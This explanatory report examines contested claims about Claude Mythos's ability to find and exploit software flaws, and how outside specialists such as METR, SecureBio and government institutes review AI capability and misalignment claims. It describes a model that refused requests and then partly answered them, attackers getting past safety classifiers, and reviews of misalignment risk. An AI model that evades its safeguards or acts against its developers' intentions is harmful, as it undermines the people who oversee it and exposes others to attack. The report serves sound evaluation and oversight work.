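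Secrecy was also easier to justify in the biology cases. Publishing the scientists' names could have ruined or endangered people who had done nothing worse than use a forbidden chatbot. In the espionage case, some of the secrecy protected victims and investigations, but explaining what Anthropic had counted to arrive at 80 to 90 percent would not have helped an attacker or exposed anyone.

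## Claude Mythos and the argument over finding software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software for a general release. Few outsiders could use it, but software flaws usually become public after they are fixed, so critics had more evidence to examine than they had with Anthropic's reports of misuse. Two security companies reproduced several of the discoveries Anthropic had showcased, using models that anyone can use. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, reported that Mythos had found only one minor flaw in it. However, the makers of the Firefox browser credited Mythos with finding 271 flaws in their software.

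### What Anthropic claimed

After a month of testing, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They reported thousands of flaws that they believed to be of high or critical severity. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With no human help after the first instruction, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server.

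Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. In another test, each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes and one that was more serious. Mythos caused 595 minor crashes and a handful of more serious ones, and in ten cases took full control of what the program did next.

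Anthropic said in Claude Mythos's system card that it had restricted access because of the model's ability to find software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected companies and open-source developers use the model first, with up to $100 million in credits, so they could repair important software before models like Mythos became widely available.

Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because developers had repaired less than 1 percent of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the developers. A fingerprint proves that someone had a particular file on a particular date but, as they acknowledged, nothing about what the file contains.

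They also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and woken up to a working one. This claim matters most for misuse, but the evidence for it is thin. They did not report how many engineers tried or how often they failed, and people who build AI models are not typical amateurs.

### Recognising, finding and exploiting a flaw

For a model, recognising a flaw means explaining what is wrong with a given piece of code. Finding one means searching a whole program, often thousands of files, and picking out the faulty code without raising too many false alarms. Exploiting one means building a working attack, usually against software with several layers of protection.

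A hypothetical program shows how much harder it is to find a flaw than to recognise one. The program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), and one of them has a serious flaw. A model always flags the flawed function but also flags 5 percent of the sound ones. It scores 100 percent if testers show it only the flawed function, but on the whole program it produces about 500 false alarms, and developers have to check about 250 of them, on average, before they reach the real flaw.

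With tools like those in Google's Project Naptime, a model can remove many of these false alarms itself by testing whether a suspected flaw crashes the program. Skill at exploiting flaws therefore makes a model more useful for finding them.

Anthropic's case for restricting access depended mainly on the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that public models such as Opus 4.6 "remain extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but were much less effective at creating exploits. Many of the objections concerned finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had already acknowledged public models could do well.

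### AISLE's test of smaller models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Only one model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another partly explained it, although the question had hinted at the kind of error to consider.

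Fort had already done most of the searching by choosing the function. A model that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this problem, Fort tested seven models on the repaired FreeBSD function. They wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs, and only one model was right every time. Repaired code may look more suspicious than ordinary code, so the false-alarm rate across a whole program could be lower, but the first result was clearly little evidence that the models could find flaws.

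Fort acknowledged that the tests did not cover searching a whole codebase or building an exploit, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He argued that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a well-designed system can narrow the search until a cheap model is good enough. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe this.

AISLE's earlier discoveries support the argument better than the test does. By April 2026 the company had found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. It used a range of models that did not include Mythos. AI systems could therefore find important unknown flaws before Mythos, though this does not show how many Mythos would have found for the same money.

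AISLE then released a simple program that uses small models to scan whole codebases, and reported that it had rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE's *System Over Model* explains that the program's instructions focus on memory flaws, and that small models presumably lag behind Mythos on other kinds. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar ran the program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that anyone can download. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run cast doubt on that. If a small model finds a flaw only on some runs, users need several runs and someone to sort through the results.

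### Vidoc's replication

Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, came closer to Anthropic's method. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes its tests of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a free coding agent. Vidoc chose the file, but the model divided it into sections and assigned a separate agent to each. The FreeBSD flaw was in section 30 of 42. Vidoc ran each model three times on flaws in five programs.

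| Program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (encryption) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Not found in 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video) | Partly identified | Partly identified |
| wolfSSL (encryption) | Partly identified | Partly identified |

Anthropic also assigned each of its agents a different file, after Mythos had ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, so choosing the file gives the models less help than it might seem. The costs were similar. Vidoc paid less than $30 per file, and Anthropic paid less than $20,000 for a thousand runs on OpenBSD, or under $20 per run.

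Vidoc did not cover what happens in the other files, publish a count of false alarms, or say whether its agents could search the web, where descriptions of the flaws had already appeared. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, got a very different result. It gave public models the relevant FreeBSD and OpenBSD files with a simple instruction to find vulnerabilities, and none correctly identified either flaw. Dividing the file into sections may have made the difference, which would support Fort's point about systems.

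Vidoc did not try to build the FreeBSD exploit. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that another group had used Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw in four hours, three days after it was repaired. Carlini and colleagues had already said that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos did not. That difference matters to an attacker without the necessary skills, but less to an expert.

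The blog also argues that Mythos merely retrieved the answer, because its training data contained a fix from 2007. Even if the model learned from that fix, it still found the flaw in FreeBSD's code that human reviewers had missed for 17 years.

### One flaw in curl

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, was the most influential criticism from a maintainer of important software. Anthropic's programme for open-source projects had promised Stenberg access to Mythos, but after weeks of delay someone else used it to scan curl and sent him the report in May 2026.

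The report covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team had confirmed one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs without presenting them as security flaws, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them.

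He had expected a long list and concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had, though he added that it might do better on other software.

Stenberg wrote that AI tools were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that projects which had never used them would probably find a huge number. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including perhaps a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. Many of the easier flaws had therefore been fixed before Mythos searched the code.

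### 271 flaws in Firefox

In April Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called 271 "an extraordinary number". Mozilla, which develops Firefox and was working with Anthropic, judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, but said it had found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have.

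Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* listed 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Readers can also use its figures to estimate where all 423 of Firefox's security fixes in April came from.

| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos, announced with Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
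| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, before the large jump in April. Mythos accounted for about eight times as many of April's fixes as the other models did, but Mozilla did not report how long it ran each model.

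After receiving Anthropic's first reports in February, Mozilla's engineers also built software that tested suspected flaws automatically, and tuned it with Opus 4.6 before switching to Mythos. The increase from 22 fixes to 271 therefore came from a better model, the new testing software and probably a longer search. Mozilla credited both the models and its own techniques.

### Why both results can be true

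Past searches alone could produce a large gap between the number of flaws a new model finds in Firefox and the number it finds in curl, even if the model is no better than earlier ones. Suppose two programs each begin with 100 flaws that AI can find, and every model finds 80 percent of those present. Nobody has scanned the first program, so the new model finds 80. Two earlier models have already scanned the second and left four, so the new model finds about three.

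Firefox is also a much larger program, and the projects counted flaws differently. Curl's single confirmed flaw received its own number in the public CVE catalogue, while Mozilla grouped its 271 flaws and others found internally under three numbers. Mozilla also rated most memory errors as high severity without checking whether an attacker could use them, because it preferred to spend the time on repairs. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox.

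However, curl still had vulnerabilities when Mythos scanned it. In June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, announced that the latest release had fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest issue ever reported in curl, so at least some had been in the code that Mythos examined. The earlier clean-up explains why the easy flaws were gone, but not why Mythos missed the ones that remained.

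Differences in effort may explain much of the rest. Mythos had scanned curl once, whereas Anthropic had run it a thousand times on OpenBSD and Mozilla had built a whole system around it. AISLE observed that Stenberg's post had prompted a wave of research on curl, so many people were searching at once. Even a week of dedicated work could produce few confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reported that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, had found 22 issues, of which the project had so far confirmed one as a vulnerability.

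AISLE did better than Mythos again in August. By AISLE's account, it submitted 29 reports to curl just after Stenberg had documented that Mythos had found nothing there, and he posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Curl's security team accepted six of the 29 as vulnerabilities within days, so six to zero is the fairer score. The result supports AISLE's claim that a specialised system can beat a more famous model, at least on a program the company has studied closely. It cannot show which underlying model is better, because the systems and probably the amount of searching also differed.

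By AISLE's own count, it and Anthropic each found three FreeBSD vulnerabilities in the same release cycle. AISLE, a competitor of Anthropic, chose these comparisons, and both companies may have had unpublished findings.

### The 181 Firefox exploits

Critics also objected that the increase from 2 to 181 Firefox exploits rested on very few distinct flaws. Anthropic's system card confirms this. In the test, Mythos received crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, sorted into 50 categories, and made five attempts at each category, or 250 in all. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever category it started from.

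In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the security researcher David Lie wrote that Mythos had turned flaws it had found in Firefox into "181 usable attacks". But Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and most of the 181 successes were different attempts to exploit the same two flaws. The attacks would also have needed further work to succeed against an ordinary copy of Firefox, because the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploited flaw can do.

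Anthropic repeated the test without the two flaws, and Mythos still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, Mythos exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. That is a much smaller lead than 181 to 2. The larger numbers are still useful, because an attacker needs only one good flaw and Mythos could repeatedly identify and exploit the most promising ones.

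Two new academic benchmarks provided a broader test. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on ExploitBench, which has 41 repaired flaws from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench kept an important sandbox switched on. Mythos achieved the highest level of control on 21 of the flaws. Only one other model reached that level on any flaw, and it did so on two with a specially built system.

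ExploitGym has 898 flaws from a wider range of software. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. However, the standard version of this test switches off security protections. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but university researchers had led their design, and the ExploitBench team checked the Claude results and transcripts.

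These results largely answer the objection about too few flaws. But they don't show whether the models can find flaws, because the models received information about each one in advance.

### Independent tests and the comparison with GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos could carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had completed the task. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

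The simulated company had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version completed the company simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six on the company simulation could easily be chance, but completing the industrial one was new.

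Sceptics also compared Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found the two essentially tied on all comparable cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offered two explanations in June. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos instead of the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several of the tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

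Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them testing exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Mythos clearly did better on the hardest exploit tests.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities published across 21 large organisations was 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. Palo Alto Networks reported that several companies' frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. Cloudflare noted that Mythos raised few false alarms, and Amazon's cloud business found it better than earlier models. All three were partners in Project Glasswing.

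The partners had also received a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points partly addresses this. Each model had one run at each entry point, and Mythos caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. But a run with Mythos may cost more, and a crash is not always a useful discovery. In a clearer comparison, several models would get the same budget, system and unsearched programs, and developers would check the results without knowing which model produced them.

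### Schneier's call for shared data

Lie and Schneier, who reportedly advises AISLE, thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but complained that it had shown the public only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that human experts agreed exactly with the severity ratings in 89 percent of 198 reports, but it had not said how often the model flagged sound code. Nobody could calculate that rate from the 198 reports, because Anthropic had filtered the findings before sending them to the experts.

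Later evidence suggests that the false-alarm rate depends on the type of flaw. A tool can confirm a memory error by detecting the illegal access, and Carlini and colleagues reported no false alarms for such errors in FFmpeg. No comparable tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic. The three false alarms in curl concerned documented behaviour, which a person had to judge.

Schneier and Lie also worried that the roughly 50 organisations with access, mostly large suppliers of common software, could not replace specialists in medical devices or industrial controls. An attacker with that knowledge might use a similar model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers. Anthropic's duty to keep unrepaired flaws secret was no reason to withhold the overall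 figures, which would have answered the question about false alarms without exposing any of those flaws.

### What survived by late 2026

Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up well. Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at building them, on many different flaws, and AISLE and Vidoc did not test whether the models they used could match it. The broader claim, common in press coverage, that only Mythos could find such flaws has held up less well. Older models with good systems had been finding them for months, as Anthropic had partly acknowledged. AISLE's and Vidoc's results therefore gave software developers a good reason to start searching with public models at once, but were a weak argument against restricting a model that could also write the exploits.

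Newer models soon made the comparison with Opus 4.6 less important. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better at cybersecurity than the preview, along with Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 except when safety classifiers detect a dangerous request and intervene, in which case it performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI cited a difficult test of complete attacks in which Opus 4.8 succeeded 17 percent of the time and Mythos 5 succeeded 37 percent. The risk from a model like Fable 5 depends in practice on whether attackers can get past its classifiers, which a test of the unrestricted model does not measure.

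Stenberg's broader view of AI tools looks better supported than his verdict on Mythos. In the autumn, he announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a release due on 14 October would fix 22 more vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. Together with the 18 fixed in June, that made 40 in two releases, compared with 188 in curl's history up to May. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that another curl maintainer had enrolled the project at the end of October in a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source software. Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses, so the results may not settle how good Mythos was either.

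## Ways of bringing outside specialists into the review of capability claims

Most of the critics in these disputes worked from published reports, after a company had released its model or made its claim. Companies, governments and research organisations have also tried to consult specialists earlier or give them more information. These arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the specialists and what they can see and publish.

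| Arrangement | Who chooses the specialists | What they see | When | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of test methods | The company | A draft paper and unpublished details of the tests | Weeks before release | A review that the company approves |
| Testing of an unreleased model | The company, or a government institute | The model, for a limited time | Shortly before release | Results, sometimes without the sensitive parts |
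| Confidential review of evidence | The company chooses an evaluator, which assigns its own staff | Internal reports, and sometimes data and interviews | After the company has drawn its own conclusion | Conclusions, and any evidence the company does not redact |
| Expert committee | A scientific academy | Mainly published research | Over a year or more | A full report |
| Forecasting study | Researchers | Public information | Before the event | All the forecasts |

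None of these arrangements obliged a company to follow the specialists' advice, though OpenAI published its answers to some of it.

### Reviewing the test methods

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. To estimate how dangerous others could make it, OpenAI's researchers first trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High capability threshold, and this result contributed to its decision to release the model.

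OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, the senior member of the Illinois hacking group, to review the method while there was still time to change it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

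METR submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve its tests or elicitation and that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Some of the most useful advice concerned ProtocolQA, the test of flawed laboratory procedures that Righetti had examined in the dispute over o1-preview. By METR's account, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. An error in this one test could therefore have put a model on the wrong side of the High threshold. METR asked for further checks and for training data that more closely resembled the test. OpenAI did both and wrote a new test of 156 questions about procedures not available online, with a baseline from 12 scientists with doctorates.

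Here the company listed its changes and linked them to the reviewers' recommendations. This is much clearer evidence of influence than in Righetti's case, where OpenAI made similar changes without attributing them to a critic.

OpenAI also explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to stop using ProtocolQA when deciding whether a model had reached High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal that its other tests did not. Another was to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing it on the rest. Because OpenAI published its reasons and not only the number of recommendations it accepted, outsiders can judge those reasons.

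OpenAI was less open about the threshold for rating a model High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurements, but they could not check whether OpenAI had drawn the right conclusion from them. The model card does not report whether the reviewers agreed with that conclusion.

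METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR wrote that its conclusions had not changed, but the deleted passage was about OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the main point on which METR remained dissatisfied.

### Testing a model before release

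Outside testers can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's results. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. The later version scored 52 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any of the virologists who had taken it. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning the models.

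The conversations revealed things that the scores did not. The models discussed concepts more freely than practical details. The scientists thought this would probably make the models less useful to novices, but that the models might still help experienced people plan their research. The scientists also noticed that the models sometimes refused a request and then answered part of it. Counting only refusals would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

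A week was too short for SecureBio to test systematically whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. The later version refused so many tasks in a protein design test that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. Switching off the filters had not removed the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. To measure its ability, SecureBio would have needed a version trained not to refuse, like the one OpenAI gave the experts in its GPT-4 study.

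Government institutes have tested unreleased models too. In December 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes reported their tests of o1 in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. Specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Few private evaluators could assemble such a group, and its members do not depend on AI companies for their income.

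The two institutes got different results when they tested o1's hacking ability. The American institute found that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public challenges and the best other model solved 35 percent, a gap of four challenges. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The British institute used a different set of 47 challenges. On those at apprentice level, o1 solved 36 percent and the best other model solved 46 percent. Testing by only one institute would have given readers a clearer but less reliable answer.

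The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using software tools, so they had to adapt their own programs. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions.

The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December, but the public did not see them until 18 December. The British institute withheld its biology findings from the public. This protected sensitive information but left outsiders with only the American institute's biology results, which came mostly from multiple-choice questions.

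Reviewers who know the subject well can partly make up for a lack of time. The curl security team, for example, needed only several hours to reject four of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos had "confirmed". But the team had a specific list of flaws to check, while SecureBio and the institutes had to look for abilities that might appear only after much more elicitation.

### Seeing a company's internal evidence

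Tests of a model cannot settle a claim that depends on a company's private records, such as Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine confidential evidence on whether the company's models might act against their developers' intentions (misalignment) and on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Reviewers could use the same arrangement for claims about weapons or hacking.

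For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only an internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

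METR had much better access for its November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

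The access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August the company had said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher one was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but readers could easily have thought the true figure was well below 2.

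In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones, so it did not accept METR's point about the mid-July models. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced the filing but does not prove it.

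Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

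METR withheld less from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access. It stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers must take more of the November assessment on trust, particularly because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might have interpreted the same material differently.

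Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also suggested that Congress should want to see the full version and subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then compare the public conclusions with the private evidence without revealing that evidence to the company's competitors.

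To prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules make companies more willing to share evidence, but they make it harder for an evaluator to ask an outside virologist or security specialist for a second opinion.

A confidential review can still leave a public record of its effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, one of which took into account changes it expected the company to make. It explained the differences in an appendix, so readers could see METR's views both before and after the changes.

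### Expert committees

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the government. For each study they appoint a committee, check its members for conflicts of interest and ask other specialists to review the draft. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI called for a study of AI and biosecurity, and the Academies' committee published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. No AI company chose the committee's members or could redact its report, so it was more independent of developers than METR's reviews were.

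The committee looked mainly at specialised biological software. It found that such software could design relatively simple things such as toxins and help with some changes to existing pathogens, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch. One reason it gave was a shortage of suitable training data.

In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete, working virus genomes. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team steered the designs towards a natural bacteriophage that scientists have studied for decades. It tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

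If designing a new virus from scratch means producing any working viral genome that does not exist in nature, this experiment made the committee's finding out of date within six months. The finding still held if the virus has to be unlike any known one, because the researchers had started from a natural example. The experiment also did not show that AI could design a virus that infects people.

The committee described the tools available in early 2025, so a later experiment does not show that it was wrong at the time. However, the researchers behind that experiment had adapted AI models from the Evo family, and earlier Evo models were already public when the committee reported, so the ability may have existed before anybody demonstrated it. People who test the software themselves have some chance of finding such abilities, which a committee that reviews published research will miss.

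Some specialists still hold a view close to the committee's. One is Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses move between species. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (October 2026), Kaelber noted that scientists had already grown AI-designed viruses, but wrote that the tools "cannot invent novel viruses from whole cloth". Kaelber did not find this very reassuring, because the tools can already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses. Kaelber therefore sees the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses as the cornerstone of defence.

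Kaelber's figures for a related task show why a long study can quickly become outdated. With the best methods of 2022, about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a target did so. By 2025, AI had raised the proportion to about half. A committee that takes 17 months can weigh a large literature carefully, but its statements about what software cannot do need regular updates. A smaller standing group could have explained soon after the bacteriophage result which parts of the committee's finding still held.

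### Forecasts by specialists

Specialists can also estimate when a capability will arrive and how much it would matter. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with good track records about the risk from chatbots. One question was when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the institute published their answers.

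The experts also estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, which they thought would rise to 1.5 percent once AI reached certain capabilities, including this test result. Over ten years, these figures correspond to risks of about 3 percent and 14 percent. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders could together bring the yearly figure back down to about 0.4 percent.

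By their own estimates, then, the risk had already increased about fivefold. But someone surprised by how early a model passes a test might reasonably change their mind about what the test measures, rather than conclude that an epidemic has become more likely. To find out, the institute would have had to ask the same people again after they learned the result. The risk estimates are also much harder to check than the forecast of a test score, because such epidemics are rare.

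Most experts made the opposite error about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, expecting AI to help novices more than it measurably did. Two studies are not enough to establish a general bias, but together they suggest that specialists should forecast test results and practical success separately.

Forecasting has practical advantages over the other arrangements. Researchers can choose participants without a company's permission, collect many opinions in a few months and publish them all. But participants usually have no access to unreleased models and may not even know what the newest public ones can do. Showing them current test results before they answer would correct some of the resulting errors.

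### Reporting standards and outside audits

All these arrangements involve few people, but any specialist could examine companies' tests if the companies published more about them. Under STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, companies would report details such as the number and qualifications of graders. Applying it would have shown at once that OpenAI had published no expert score for the Gryphon tacit-knowledge test in 2024, which Righetti found only by going through the system card.

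A reporting standard is quick and cheap to apply and requires no confidential access, but it cannot show whether a company has reported its results truthfully or left out an unfavourable test. Somebody with access still has to check the published account against the private records.

In September 2026, AI companies in the United States signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may start before it is settled what they should measure the companies against.

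Illinois has gone further by making audits a legal duty, which is harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary promise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a state law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

However, an audit may not involve domain experts. An auditor who knows no virology can check that a company ran the tests it promised and applied its own threshold, but judging whether those tests provide useful evidence about biological weapons requires someone with relevant expertise. Anthropic is already working with the consultancy Accenture, METR and SecureBio, which together offer a wider range of skills than any one of them. Yearly audits would also be too infrequent to examine each new model before its release.

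### Whether invited reviewers are independent

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them now work in its offices with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions. But the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

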